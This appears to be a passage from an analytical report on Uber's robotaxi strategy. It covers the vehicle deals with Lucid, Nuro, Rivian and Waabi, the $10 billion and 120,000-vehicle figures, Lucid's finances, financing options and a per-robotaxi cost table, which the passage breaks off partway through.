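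The deal involves three kinds of payment. Uber or a fleet partner buys the cars. Uber also pays Nuro a licensing fee for every mile, according to Axios' *Cash cab* (2025), and it has bought shares in both Lucid and Nuro. The share purchases don't pay for any vehicles. Uber's first investment in Lucid was $300 million. Uber did not disclose the size of its Nuro investment, but EVMagz cited a person familiar with the agreement who said it was larger than the one in Lucid.

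A per-mile fee leaves most of the risk of slow hours with the car's owner. Nuro earns less when a car sits idle, but the owner has already paid for the car. Uber is therefore relying on its claim that it can keep robotaxis busy.

The price of the car makes that easier. In August 2026 Khosrowshahi told investors that the Lucid could cost $70,000 to $80,000, compared with more than $200,000 for the converted cars of early 2025. At that price, 20,000 cars would cost $1.4 billion to $1.6 billion, excluding Nuro's fees.

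Cheaper cars also weaken Uber's case for keeping human drivers to cover peak hours. A $75,000 car that lasts five years costs about $41 a day. In the imaginary city described earlier, each extra robotaxi bought for peak hours would save about $69 a day in drivers' pay. That leaves about $28 a day after the cost of the car, which might not cover charging, cleaning, repairs and software, but any shortfall would be much smaller than with a $200,000 car.

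In March 2026 Lucid announced that it and Uber were finalizing a deal for its coming Midsize vehicles, at a scale similar to the Gravity program, according to AAP. On 14 April the companies raised Uber's total order by 15,000 to at least 35,000 vehicles, WardsAuto reported. In its announcement, which its law firm O'Melveny (2026) republished, Lucid calls the 35,000 a "purchase commitment" by Uber but gives no delivery schedule or split between Gravity and Midsize vehicles.

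At the same time, Uber agreed to invest another $200 million in Lucid, which brought its total investment to $500 million. An affiliate of Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF), Lucid's main financial backer, committed $550 million, and Lucid raised $300 million more by selling common stock.

Lucid plans to sell the Midsize from under $50,000, partly because it needs a smaller battery. That price is for the ordinary car, and a robotaxi with a full set of sensors and computers would presumably cost more. Khosrowshahi said the Midsize gave Uber a clearer path to better economics on each vehicle. The expanded order's savings therefore depend on a car that Lucid has not yet started selling.

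The Gravity robotaxi is much further along. Nuro started testing it on public roads in December 2025. Employees of the partner companies began taking test rides through the Uber app in early 2026, and in April Nuro got California's permit for driverless testing, according to Lucid. In June the partners chose Houston as their second city and planned to launch there by 2027 (dpa-AFX, *Uber, Nuro And Lucid To Launch Robotaxi Service In Houston By 2027*, 2026).

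In August Lucid still hoped to begin building the final version in the fourth quarter and launch the service in late 2026, according to Carscoops' *Lucid Delays Its Sub-$50K Cosmos As Part Of Sweeping Reset* (2026). On 24 November Nuro and Uber announced that they had begun tests in the Bay Area without a safety operator. Employees would get the first driverless rides, followed by the public in the first quarter of 2027, according to GeekRadar's *Uber’s Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver’s seat empty* (2026).

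### Rivian: 10,000 expected, 40,000 to negotiate

Rivian, an American maker of electric trucks and SUVs, would supply both the car and the driving software. Uber and Rivian announced the partnership in March 2026 in *Uber and Rivian Partner to Deploy up to 50,000 Fully Autonomous Robotaxis*. They expect Uber or its fleet partners to buy 10,000 robotaxis based on the R2, Rivian's new mid-size SUV, and service to start in San Francisco and Miami in 2028.

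The other 40,000 are much less certain. The announcement describes an option "to negotiate the purchase" of these vehicles beginning in 2030. Either company could still decline the deal, whereas an ordinary purchase option would require Rivian to sell on agreed terms if Uber chose to buy. Even if Rivian reaches every milestone, the companies expect to have "thousands" of driverless R2s in 25 cities by the end of 2031, well short of 50,000.

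According to Rivian's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator, Uber's subsidiary will buy $300 million of Rivian shares once the deal meets the usual closing conditions, including regulatory approval. It can then invest up to $950 million more, in four steps, as Rivian reaches agreed milestones. Some of these require "proven autonomy quality", and Rivian has to reach them by specific dates. The filing does not disclose the tests Rivian has to pass.

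The filing also prices the later shares at their average over the 30 trading days before each milestone. If a milestone is worth $200 million, for example, Uber would get 13.3 million shares at an average of $15, but only 10 million if investors who expect Rivian to succeed had already pushed the average to $20. The deal therefore gives Uber a supplier with more money and a strong reason to finish on time, but not a bargain on the shares when Rivian's technology works.

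Uber has committed to buy a minimum number of vehicles during certain periods, but the filing's summary of the contract doesn't give the number. Fortune reported that the purchase depends on Rivian meeting development and validation milestones, so not all 10,000 are a firm order. The two companies will set prices for the next phase only after Rivian reaches one of the autonomy milestones, and they have up to a year to do so.

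In return, Rivian has agreed not to sell vehicles with its Level 4 system to Uber's direct competitors for a set period. A Level 4 system can drive without human help within defined limits, such as a mapped area of a city. Rivian must also wait for a period after the companies launch in a new market before it can supply a competitor there. The agreement lasts ten years, but either side can end it if the other commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it within 90 days.

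Rivian began delivering the R2 to the public in 2026, but it agreed to sell Uber robotaxis before finishing the Level 4 system they need to drive themselves, and that system is still unfinished. The version of the R2 planned for late 2026 has 11 cameras, five radars and a lidar, and Rivian intends to use data from customers' cars to improve its software. Its chief executive, RJ Scaringe, said the Uber deal would help "accelerate our path to level 4 autonomy".

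In the same filing, Rivian dropped its forecast of a 2027 profit before interest, tax and some other costs, because it expected to spend more on autonomy research. In August 2026, Khosrowshahi told investors that Rivian would "perhaps" be in San Francisco and Miami in 2028.

### Waabi: 25,000 with no date

Waabi, which was developing software for self-driving trucks, announced in January 2026 that it would also make robotaxis. It raised $750 million, and Uber promised about $250 million more if Waabi met certain milestones, according to Axios' *Self-driving truck company Waabi raises $1B to expand into robotaxis* (2026). Uber also invested in the $750 million round, as its law firm Cooley (2026) disclosed, so its total commitment is larger than $250 million.

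Axios reported that Waabi had agreed to deploy at least 25,000 robotaxis exclusively on Uber, but the companies were less definite. Waabi said that Uber's money would support deploying 25,000 or more "over time", and a week later Uber told investors that the number was a "goal". The American Bazaar noted that the companies had not said when they might reach it.

Uber's $250 million could not pay for 25,000 vehicles. It comes to $10,000 per vehicle, and Waabi also needs the money for development. If each vehicle cost $75,000, about the same as the Lucid, the fleet would cost nearly $1.9 billion. Someone else would have to provide most of that, or Uber would have to commit much more.

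Waabi's main technical argument is that one AI system can learn to drive both trucks and cars. Its trucking work should help with tasks common to both, such as predicting what other vehicles will do. A robotaxi also has to pull over safely in a busy street, deal with pedestrians at close range and cope with passengers who change their minds. Waabi had no passenger service when it made the deal, so neither Uber nor its investors had results from one to assess.

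Of the three deals, Waabi's is the furthest from an order. Uber has offered to pay Waabi as it makes progress, and Waabi has offered exclusivity, but the companies have not named a carmaker or a first city. Counting these 25,000 vehicles alongside Lucid's 35,000 makes the 120,000 total seem more certain than it is.

### What the other partners add

Uber's smaller or less clearly defined deals give it more cities and more types of vehicle. The table in InsideEVs' *Uber Wants To Win The Autonomous Vehicle Race* lists the Hyundai Ioniq 5 with Motional's software, the Toyota Sienna with May Mobility's, and Volkswagen's ID. Buzz, but gives no numbers for them. All three carmakers build millions of vehicles a year, so they could supply a large robotaxi fleet much more easily than Lucid if the software worked and somebody paid for the cars.

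Other partners take Uber into particular markets. On the August 2026 call, Khosrowshahi listed the launches he expected by the end of the year:

- Zoox, which is owned by Amazon and builds its own vehicle, in Las Vegas.
- Wayve in London and in Tokyo, where it is working with Nissan.
- Baidu, the Chinese search and AI company, in London.
- Pony.ai, a Chinese developer, with the Croatian company Verne in Zagreb.

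With both Wayve and Baidu in London, Uber could compare their driving software on the same streets and send more trips to the better one. That is hard in Austin, where Uber depends on Waymo. Khosrowshahi said Uber wanted "a competitive playing field with attractive commercials", meaning that several suppliers should have to compete for its business.

Nvidia contributes less directly, by making the chips that many AVs use and releasing Alpamayo, a family of AI driving models that other companies can download and adapt. A carmaker without its own driving software could start with Alpamayo and spend less on basic research. Khosrowshahi expects vehicles from the Nvidia partnership in Los Angeles and San Francisco in 2027, and in 28 cities by 2028.

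He compares this with chatbots. A few years ago many people expected one AI model to dominate, but several companies now have strong models, and there are free ones too. If driving software goes the same way, developers will need customers more than Uber needs any single developer.

Khosrowshahi acknowledged that AVs, unlike chatbots, are "physical, regulated systems". Someone who dislikes a chatbot's answer can try another chatbot a minute later, but a robotaxi developer has to prove that its system is safe in each city before it carries anyone. A free model may shorten development, but it doesn't provide the test miles, the permits or a team to run the cars.

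Nvidia's role also makes the 120,000 figure harder to reconstruct. Nvidia works with carmakers that have their own deals with Uber, and Lucid names it as a partner. Adding an Nvidia target to a carmaker's order might therefore count some vehicles twice.

### AV Labs and the data partners need

Besides money and customers, Uber offers its partners data. Its AV Labs unit sends out cars with sensors to record what happens on the road, and partners can use the recordings to improve their software. In February 2026 Uber listed data collection among the services it was building for AV companies. Unlike the Advanced Technologies Group that Uber sold to Aurora, AV Labs is meant to help other companies build self-driving systems.

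Data has become more valuable because the software works differently now. Many newer systems replace the separate steps of detection, prediction and planning with an end-to-end model, a single neural network that learns to turn sensor data into driving decisions. Engineers write fewer rules for such a model and train it on more examples, so it needs recordings of a great many situations, including rare ones.

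A small developer is slow to collect data on rare situations. If a child runs out from behind a parked bus once in every 100,000 miles of city driving, a company with 100 test cars that each drive 100 miles a day would record this about once every ten days. It would need years to collect the hundreds of examples, at different speeds and in different light, required to train and test its software properly. With ten times as many cars, it would record about one example a day.

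Developers can also replay a recording to their software and compare its decision with what the human driver did. If the driver braked and the software would have kept going, engineers have found a possible mistake without putting anyone in danger. But if the software would have changed lanes, the recording doesn't show how the car behind would have responded, so engineers have to simulate that part or test it on the road.

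The recordings will be worth more to some partners than to others. Rivian gets data from its customers' cars and Waymo from its own large fleet. Waabi, which has done most of its work on trucks, has more to gain from recordings of city streets. But its sensors may differ from Uber's in type or height, and Waabi would have to adjust for that.

Uber benefits if AV Labs helps its weaker partners catch up, because it would then have more suppliers to choose from. Khosrowshahi also told investors that launching in more cities would speed up data collection, which he said was driving the newer end-to-end models.

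### Can Lucid build the cars?

Lucid's financial troubles could disrupt Uber's plan because Lucid has the largest firm order. In February 2026 Lucid cut 12 percent of its workforce, according to Bloomberg's *Lucid Cuts Hundreds of Workers in Latest Blow to EV Industry* (2026). In June it announced more US job cuts and dropped one of two shifts at its Arizona factory. It also suspended its production forecast for the year, and its new chief executive, Silvio Napoli, began reviewing the whole business.

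On 4 August, the day before Uber announced its 120,000 vehicles, Lucid published a plan to save $1.4 billion in cash during 2026. It expected to save $600 million to $800 million by holding fewer unsold cars, about $500 million by spending less on factories and equipment, and about $200 million in operating costs. Lucid named the robotaxi program as one of its four top priorities, so the cuts did not apply directly to Uber's order. It then had nearly 100 test vehicles in the Bay Area and Houston.

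Lucid delayed the Midsize's launch from late 2026 to the second half of 2027, Roy (2026) reported for Reuters. Napoli told Roy that the company had launched its existing models "a bit in haste" and that he would wait until the Midsize was good enough. He admitted to investors that Lucid had missed commitments and responded too slowly to quality problems, according to The Next Web's *We launched products before they were ready*. The delay may give Uber a better car, but it also pushes back the cheaper half of Lucid's robotaxi plan.

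A few weeks earlier Lucid had denied a report that it might file for bankruptcy or leave the stock market, calling it "completely false". When an analyst asked on Uber's call whether Lucid could still deliver, Khosrowshahi said he was confident mainly because Uber's order guaranteed Lucid a large volume of sales and the PIF was backing the company. He added that Napoli's cuts were tough but necessary, and that Lucid and Nuro were working well together.

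The guaranteed volume does help with one of Lucid's problems, which is that it was building more cars than it could sell. *Lucid Production Plunges As The EV Maker Tries To Clear Inventory* (Dnistran, 2026) reported that Lucid built 2,954 vehicles in the third quarter of 2026, 38 percent fewer than in the previous quarter, and delivered 3,806. Spread evenly over six years, Uber's original 20,000 vehicles would require about 3,300 a year, or 28 percent of Lucid's output at its third-quarter pace. The factory has room for that because Lucid had already dropped a shift to reduce the excess production.

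It is much less clear whether Lucid can make money on the order. Its third-quarter revenue was $350 million, or about $92,000 per vehicle delivered, and it still made a heavy loss. Uber's price is lower, at $70,000 to $80,000 per vehicle. A large order can reduce the cost of each car by keeping the factory busier, and Lucid won't need showrooms or advertising to sell to Uber. But if each robotaxi costs more to build than Uber pays, Uber's guarantee to buy 35,000 will increase Lucid's losses.

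Khosrowshahi's point about the PIF has held up so far. In November the fund increased a loan facility for Lucid by $1.75 billion. This raised Lucid's available funds to $3.75 billion, which the company expects to last into the fourth quarter of 2027, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Lucid Group Q3 2026* (2026). Lucid (2026) also reported using 30 percent less cash than in the previous quarter.

Without the new credit, Lucid would have had about $2.0 billion, compared with $3.0 billion at the end of June. The PIF's help was a loan that Lucid will eventually have to repay, and Lucid's liabilities had already left shareholders' equity at minus $2.1 billion. The PIF is also a large investor in Uber and has a representative on Uber's board. This gives it another reason to keep Lucid going, so its support is weak evidence that an outside investor would consider the robotaxi order sound.

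Uber has probably lost most of the $300 million it first invested in Lucid. Its subsidiary received 13.7 million shares under the July 2025 agreement, according to Lucid (2026). If those shares account for the full amount, Uber paid nearly $22 for each. On the afternoon of 4 November 2026 they were trading at about $3.46, making the holding worth about $47 million. Uber may see the loss as part of the price of securing a supply of robotaxis, in which case the investment will have been worthwhile only if the cars arrive.

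Lucid's money should last only slightly past the planned launch of the Midsize, so if the car is delayed again, Lucid may have to go back to the PIF for more before the car brings in much revenue. Lucid plans to announce production and launch dates for the Midsize in the first quarter of 2027, when the Gravity robotaxi is also supposed to open to the public.

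## August 2026: what Uber announced and where the $10 billion goes

Uber's investments in Lucid, Rivian and Waabi, and its promises to buy vehicles, make up much of the $10 billion that Khosrowshahi described to investors on 5 August 2026. He gave three large numbers that day, which many news reports combined into a single plan.

### Three numbers, three timetables

Khosrowshahi's prepared remarks set no deadline for the money or the vehicles. Uber expected to commit the $10 billion to shares in other companies, infrastructure and offtake commitments "over the coming years", and expected its partners' 120,000 vehicles over the same period. Only the expansion from seven cities to as many as 15 had a deadline, the end of 2026.

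TechSpot's headline, *Uber is spending $10 billion to deploy 120,000 robotaxis across 15 cities* (2026), is the most complete mix-up of the three. *Uber’ın robotaksi planı*, from the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber, also reported that Uber would invest $10 billion to put 120,000 robotaxis into service. Acento's *Uber se compromete a invertir US$10 mil millones* (2026), a Spanish version of a Financial Times story, likewise reported that the $10 billion would pay for all 120,000 vehicles. Uber had not promised to buy them all, but the mistake is understandable because Krishnamurthy had described many of the vehicle commitments as an example of how Uber was using its money.

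TechSpot's headline, taken literally, implies an average of 8,000 robotaxis in each of 15 cities. In February, Uber had only hundreds in Austin and Atlanta combined. In London, one of the cities due to open next, the transport authority had cleared 15 of Wayve's cars, each with a safety operator, according to the same TechSpot article. By November, Uber expected to have about 700 fully autonomous vehicles on its network at the end of the year, according to ABC Bourse's *Uber dépasse les attentes de Wall Street* (2026), which would average about 47 per city across 15 cities.

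Some coverage also overstated the city target. Smart Cities Dive, a trade news site, traced it to Uber's earnings call on 4 February, when Khosrowshahi said he expected robotaxis in 15 cities by the end of the year. TechSpot reported this as "at least 15", but Uber said "as many as 15" in August, making 15 the maximum. Khosrowshahi may have added to the confusion by telling analysts that day, without the qualifier, that Uber was on track to be live in 15 cities.

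### The original tally

The $10 billion total predates August. It comes from the Financial Times' *Uber commits $10bn to robotaxis in strategy shift*, published on 15 April 2026, the day after Lucid announced Uber's larger order. The newspaper calculated that Uber was on track to invest more than $2.5 billion in shares and spend more than $7.5 billion on robotaxi fleets over the next few years. It based this on analysts' estimates and on people familiar with the deals.

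The announced deals account for most of the $2.5 billion. Uber had agreed to invest up to $1.25 billion in Rivian, $500 million in Lucid and about $250 million in Waabi, or $2 billion altogether. Its investments in Nuro and Wayve, and its share of Waabi's funding round, could make up the rest. Uber will pay $1.2 billion of the $2 billion only if Rivian and Waabi reach milestones.

The $7.5 billion for fleets is harder to reproduce. The Financial Times estimated that Lucid's 35,000 cars would cost at least $2 billion, which leaves about $5.5 billion for everything else. If that money covered only Rivian's first 10,000 robotaxis and Waabi's 25,000, the average cost would be $157,000 each. If it also covered the 40,000 that Uber and Rivian have only agreed to negotiate over, the average would be $73,000, close to Khosrowshahi's price for the Lucid.

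The newspaper did not publish its calculation and may have included vehicles from other partners, but the second average is much more plausible than the first. If the tally included Rivian's later vehicles, nearly $3 billion of the $10 billion is for robotaxis that Uber is not obliged to buy.

The article stated in its first sentence that Uber "has committed" the money, and mentioned a little later the condition that partners hit deployment milestones. Other outlets repeated the total with varying caution. Smart Cities Dive reported that Uber "will invest" more than $10 billion, though it described the equity investments as potential. The Business Standard's *Uber commits $10 billion to robotaxis in strategy shift* reported that Reuters could not immediately verify the total and that Uber did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.

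In August Uber gave the same total but said only that it expected to commit the money. Krishnamurthy told analysts that Uber had already announced most of the investments over the previous year or so. He did not divide the total between shares and vehicles, so the Financial Times' split remains the best guide. Investors mainly learned on 5 August that Uber endorsed the total, put the number of vehicles at 120,000, and was looking for others to help pay for them.

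Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, which developed the company's own self-driving technology, was spending about $500 million a year before Uber sold it. At that rate, $10 billion would have funded the group for 20 years.

### What Uber gets for the money

Krishnamurthy described two kinds of spending. The first is buying shares in companies that develop driving software, usually in stages tied to milestones. In return, Uber learns more about when each partner's system will be ready and gets a place at the "front of the line" when the partner starts commercial service. If a developer falls behind, Uber can withhold later payments, but it can recover earlier ones only if it finds a buyer for its stake in the developer.

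These shares also make Uber's profits harder to interpret. Uber reported net income of $2.4 billion for the second quarter of 2026, which included a pre-tax gain of $1.6 billion from revaluing the shares across its whole portfolio. That gain did not depend on how many rides Uber sold. If the shares fell in value, the loss would reduce Uber's reported profit.

Krishnamurthy claimed as a further benefit that for every dollar Uber had invested so far, its partners had raised another $2.50 from other investors. Uber's support could well make a young company easier to fund, because a promise of customers makes future sales more likely. But the ratio doesn't show how much of the other money came because of Uber.

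In Lucid's April fundraising, for example, Uber agreed to put in $200 million, while others provided or committed $850 million, or $4.25 for each of Uber's dollars. However, $550 million of that came from the PIF's affiliate, which might have provided the money anyway. Excluding that money, the figure was $1.50.

The $2.50 figure also doesn't apply to the whole $10 billion. If it held for $2.5 billion of equity investments, partners would raise another $6.25 billion. They would presumably need much of that to develop software, run factories and cover losses, so that money wouldn't pay for 120,000 vehicles.

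The second kind of spending uses Uber's balance sheet to get AV services started. Krishnamurthy listed support for fleet operations, real estate and carmakers. A city needs a depot with chargers before its first robotaxis arrive, but a fleet operator may not want to lease one until it knows the robotaxis are coming. A carmaker may also hesitate to set up production without an order. Uber can pay for the depot or guarantee the order. Khosrowshahi told investors in February that Uber was putting up capital to "guarantee supply", the Financial Times reported.

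A guarantee may cost Uber much less than its full value. Suppose Uber guarantees the sale of 1,000 robotaxis at $75,000 each, a commitment of $75 million. If fleet operators buy 800 of them, Uber pays only $15 million for the other 200. If they buy none, Uber pays the whole $75 million. This is most likely when robotaxis are losing money and Uber would least want to own them.

Uber might therefore commit $10 billion and spend far less. Khosrowshahi and Krishnamurthy did not say whether the total includes the full value of every guarantee or only what Uber expects to pay. They also did not say whether it includes AV Labs, which Khosrowshahi described as part of Uber's data and infrastructure work. AV Labs would make little difference, since even 500 sensor cars at $200,000 each would cost $100 million, or 1 percent of the $10 billion.

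### How many vehicles $10 billion could buy

Dividing $10 billion by 120,000 vehicles gives about $83,000 each, slightly more than the $70,000 to $80,000 that Khosrowshahi gave for the Lucid. The figures are close enough to suggest that the money is meant to buy the whole fleet, though that is an assumption. At his price, 120,000 vehicles would cost $8.4 billion to $9.6 billion, leaving $400 million to $1.6 billion for everything else.

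The Financial Times puts Uber's equity investments at more than $2.5 billion. Adding them to the cost of the vehicles gives $10.9 billion to $12.1 billion, excluding depots and chargers. Uber said it would commit "over" $10 billion, which might cover the lower figure but would be a strange way to describe the higher one.

Khosrowshahi told analysts that the Lucid could cost around $70,000 to $80,000, but he didn't say whether that included the sensors, the computers or the work of fitting them. He was talking about Uber's robotaxi order, so he may have meant the finished vehicle. But Lucid takes in about $92,000 for each ordinary car, so Uber might be getting a large discount, or it might have to pay for the equipment separately.

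The price almost certainly leaves out Nuro's per-mile fee and the cost of charging, cleaning, repairs and insurance, which Uber or a fleet partner will have to pay throughout the vehicle's life.

The Financial Times' estimate for the Lucid order is lower still, at a minimum of $2 billion, or about $57,000 per car. This may be because the order includes the cheaper Midsize. For example, 20,000 Gravitys at $75,000 and 15,000 Midsizes at $50,000 would cost $2.25 billion, or about $64,000 per car, which is consistent with the newspaper's minimum.

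The next table shows what the money can buy at different robotaxi prices. The last column assumes that Uber spends the whole $7.5 billion from the Financial Times' tally on vehicles and nothing on depots.

| Cost of each robotaxi | Cost of 120,000 | Number that $7.5 billion would buy |
|---|---|---|
| $57,000 (Financial Times' minimum for the Lucid order) | $6.8 billion | 132,000 |
| $70,000 (Khosrowshahi's lower figure) | $8.4 billion | 107,000 |
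| $80,000 (Khosrowshahi's higher figure) | $9.6 billion | 94,000 |
| $100,000 | $12.0 billion | 75,000 |
| $200,000 (converted cars in early 2025) | $24.0 billion | 38,000 |

Every extra $10,000 per vehicle adds $1.2 billion to the cost of the fleet. If sensors and computers raised the price to $100,000, Uber could buy at most 75,000 robotaxis, and others would have to pay for at least 45,000. Others will probably pay for more than that, because Uber will spend some of its money on depots, and fleet partners are supposed to buy some of the Lucids and Rivians. In many of Uber's earlier deals, the AV companies own the vehicles.

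### Finding others to pay

In August, Khosrowshahi wrote that Uber was considering "more efficient financing structures" and wanted outside investors to add to its own investments. Krishnamurthy said the company was working with "third-party financial sponsors" to decide what form the financing should take, but he named no investors and gave no terms.

According to the Financial Times, Uber expects fleet management companies, institutional investors and private credit funds (non-bank lenders) to help finance the vehicles. Khosrowshahi expects robotaxis to attract debt and equity, as data centers have.

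Borrowing could greatly reduce the cash Uber needs. Suppose a new company buys 10,000 robotaxis for $750 million, with 80 percent of the money coming from lenders and 10 percent each from Uber and an outside investor. Uber pays $75 million, and the company repays its loans from what the robotaxis earn. If Uber could finance all 120,000 vehicles on these terms, its share would be $900 million.

Lenders may not offer such good terms, at least at first. Data center owners can often show lenders a long lease with a large technology company, but a robotaxi's income depends on how many people take rides, what they pay and how reliably the software works. The best evidence from Uber's own network comes from a few hundred robotaxis in Austin and Atlanta, all of them Waymo's. If a borrower defaults, the lender also has to sell vehicles that can't drive themselves without a software license.

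Lenders could protect themselves by asking Uber to guarantee a minimum income for each robotaxi. Uber would then need less cash at the start but would still lose money if the robotaxis sat idle. How much risk outside investors accept therefore matters more than how much money they provide.

By November there was some doubt about whether Uber would find enough partners willing to own vehicles. In *Uber Earnings*, an analysis for the investment research firm Morningstar, Szumski (2026) argued that Waymo's decision to enter more American cities alone had made Uber more likely to have to finance autonomous vehicles itself and keep them on its balance sheet. He considered asset-light partnerships the best arrangement for Uber.

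Szumski also thought that a shortage of drivers outside the United States, partly caused by high fuel prices, might force Uber to adopt AVs faster than it would like. That would give Uber less time to wait for cheap financing.

### Uber's other plans for its cash

Uber can afford to commit $10 billion over several years. In the twelve months to June 2026, it generated $10.1 billion of free cash flow, the cash left from operations after spending on property and equipment. If free cash flow stayed at that level and Uber spread the $10 billion evenly, the plan would take about 20 percent of it each year over five years, or about a third over three years.

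But Krishnamurthy said that Uber aims to spend about half of its free cash flow on share buybacks, in which a company buys its own shares so that each remaining one represents a larger part of the business. That would be about $5 billion a year. Uber spent around $3.5 billion on buybacks in the first half of 2026, but only $510 million of that in the second quarter, because it was also buying into Delivery Hero, a German food delivery company.

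Uber spent about $4 billion that quarter on shares and derivatives that gave it an economic interest of roughly 37 percent in Delivery Hero. These purchases and the buybacks totaled $4.5 billion, while free cash flow for the quarter was $2.8 billion. Uber then offered to buy the rest of Delivery Hero.

SiliconANGLE's *Uber shares slide on mixed second quarter results, weak guidance* (2026) puts the price of the Delivery Hero acquisition at $13.7 billion. If this includes the shares Uber already held, Uber still needs about $9.7 billion. It plans to recover $1.6 billion by selling Delivery Hero's business in 14 markets. Uber will pay for the purchase with debt and existing funds, and hopes to complete it in the second half of 2027.

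At the end of June, Uber had $5.4 billion in unrestricted cash and short-term investments. It also held stakes in other companies that it valued at $12.5 billion, mostly in publicly traded companies. Uber could sell some of these shares to pay for robotaxis, but their prices change, and selling its stakes in the AV companies it is trying to support would be awkward.

At its current rate of free cash flow, Uber would have about $3 billion a year left after spending $5 billion on buybacks and $2 billion on AVs. Covering the rest of the Delivery Hero purchase from that would take nearly three years. Uber can borrow the difference, and it expects to keep a strong credit rating. But if it had to pay the full $10 billion AV commitment in cash over two years, that and the buybacks would use almost all of its free cash flow.

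Such a rush looks unlikely. In November Uber expected to have more than 2,000 fully autonomous vehicles by 2027, according to ABC Bourse. Even if Uber bought 2,000 at $75,000 each, it would spend $150 million, or 1.5 percent of the $10 billion. Uber would therefore spend most of the money for vehicles later, after the Delivery Hero purchase is supposed to close. Krishnamurthy said in November that Uber applied strict criteria to AV investments, so it may slow down if its partners do.

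Uber's free cash flow won't reliably show what the plan costs. Robotaxis that Uber buys for its own fleet count as equipment, so buying them reduces free cash flow. Buying shares in Rivian or Lucid doesn't reduce it, and neither do robotaxis that independent fleet operators buy. Uber could commit billions of dollars to AVs while reporting record free cash flow, as it did in August.

The effect on profits is also unclear so far. When Justin Post of Bank of America asked how the $10 billion would affect the income statement, Krishnamurthy replied that Uber would give investors an estimate closer to deployment. Accounting rules spread the cost of a vehicle over the years of its use. A $75,000 robotaxi that lasts five years would add $15,000 a year to Uber's costs, so owning all 35,000 Lucids at once would add $525 million a year. That alone could roughly double Uber's total depreciation and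 amortization expense, which the company forecast at $450 million to $550 million for 2026, after its usual adjustments.

### Why the shares fell

Uber's shares fell 5.3 percent on the day of the announcement, which SiliconANGLE attributed to mixed results and a disappointing forecast. Gross bookings were higher than analysts had expected, but revenue of $14.19 billion was about $50 million, or less than half a percent, lower than expected. The midpoint of Uber's forecast for third-quarter adjusted earnings was 86 cents a share, two cents below analysts' expectations.

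Revenue from rides rose only 1 percent, while gross bookings from rides rose 22 percent, because Uber's take rate on rides fell by nearly five percentage points. The British accounting change described earlier accounted for about four of those points, and Krishnamurthy attributed the rest largely to investments in cheaper kinds of ride.

Growth in Uber trips slowed by two percentage points to 18 percent, entirely because of Brazil, where people take more Uber trips than in any other country. Food delivery companies there were competing for the motorcyclists who carry Uber's passengers.

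The AV plan probably had little to do with the fall in Uber's share price. Investors had known about the $10 billion since April, and robotaxis were too small a business to affect the quarter's results. Khosrowshahi told analysts that AVs were providing hundreds of thousands of trips a week, compared with about 300 million on Uber. Still, Uber published the plan and its results on the same day, so their effects on the share price can't be fully separated.

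Robotaxis are more clearly connected to the longer decline in Uber's shares, which had fallen 13 percent in 2026 by early August. TechSpot reported that some shareholders feared robotaxis would disrupt a business built on human drivers. In April, when the shares were down almost 23 percent over six months, the Financial Times named the same fear as the main reason and also cited fuel costs and worries about consumer demand.

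Walter Piecyk, an analyst at LightShed Partners, told the newspaper that progress by Waymo and Tesla had hurt Uber's shares. He thought Uber had to invest in response without losing the shareholders who had bought the stock after the company became profitable. In the second quarter of 2026, those shareholders had more reason to complain about Delivery Hero, on which Uber had spent $4 billion that it might otherwise have used for buybacks.

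## What the plan does to Uber's business model

Uber's contracts with its partners determine who pays for a robotaxi's empty hours, repairs, crashes and falling resale value. The terms differ from one partner to the next.

### Who owns the car and who keeps the fare

Uber can pay a partner a fixed sum and keep the fare. The partner owns the car, so it pays for repairs and accidents and loses money if the car's value falls. If Uber pays for each day the car is available, Uber bears the risk of empty hours. If it pays for each completed trip, the partner bears that risk, and Uber loses money only when it has to sell rides for less than it owes the partner. A new developer would probably prefer a daily payment because it could tell its investors in advance how much each car would bring in.

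Under a commission contract, Uber takes a share of each fare and the partner keeps the rest, much as human drivers do. The partner pays for repairs and accidents and absorbs the car's loss in resale value. When the car is idle, neither side earns anything from it, but only the partner has to cover its costs.

Uber can also buy the car itself, or find a fleet operator or investor to buy it, and license the driving software. The owner then bears the cost of hours without passengers, repairs and depreciation. The car could lose value suddenly if a better model comes out or the developer stops updating the software. Liability for accidents is harder to assign. The owner's insurer might pay the injured person and then try to recover the money from the developer if the software was at fault, so much depends on the wording of the license.

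The Lucid deal is of this last type, since Uber or its fleet partners will buy the cars and pay Nuro for every mile. The Rivian deal is similar, except that Rivian supplies both the car and the software. In Austin and Atlanta, Waymo owns the cars and Uber manages the cleaning, repairs and depots, but the companies haven't disclosed how they divide the fare. Khosrowshahi discussed the Waabi deal on Uber's February 2026 call without saying who would own the vehicles.

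The choice of contract also affects Uber's reported revenue, much as the British accounting change did. If accountants treat robotaxi rides like rides with human drivers, a $15 ride with a 20 percent commission adds $3 to Uber's revenue. If Uber sells the ride itself and pays the partner $12, the same ride adds $15. Uber's profit is the same in both cases, so a rising take rate won't prove that Uber is earning more from robotaxis.

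### One robotaxi's yearly accounts

Uber hasn't published accounts for an individual robotaxi, but it has given two of the most important numbers. Khosrowshahi put the Lucid's price at $70,000 to $80,000, and he said on Uber's August call that daily trips per robotaxi on its network are often in the mid-20s to low 30s. The accounts below assume a $75,000 car that lasts five years and is then worth nothing.

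The $15 fare is an assumption, close to Uber's average of about $14.60 per trip in the third quarter of 2026, when customers spent $59.8 billion on 4.1 billion trips (secwatch.observer, *Uber Q3 gross bookings up 20% to $59.8B*, 2026). That average includes deliveries and cheap motorcycle rides abroad. American car rides often cost more, but many robotaxi trips are short.

Each trip is assumed to require eight miles of driving, including empty miles. If the car carries a passenger for 54 percent of its miles, as Waymo's did in California, the average customer travels 4.3 miles. Remote help costs $36 per car per day if one assistant, at $30 an hour, is on duty at all times for every 20 cars. Insurance is 15 percent of the fare, within the range Gridwise found for rides with human drivers.

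| Yearly item | Basis | 15 trips a day | 25 trips a day | 30 trips a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fares | $15 a trip (assumed) | $82,100 | $136,900 | $164,300 |
| Car | $75,000 (middle of Uber's range) over five years (assumed) | $15,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Software license | 30 cents a mile (assumed) | $13,100 | $21,900 | $26,300 |
| Charging and repairs | 20 cents a mile (assumed) | $8,800 | $14,600 | $17,500 |
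| Insurance | $2.25 a trip (assumed) | $12,300 | $20,500 | $24,600 |
| Cleaning and depot | $50 a day (assumed) | $18,300 | $18,300 | $18,300 |
| Remote help | $36 a day (assumed) | $13,100 | $13,100 | $13,100 |
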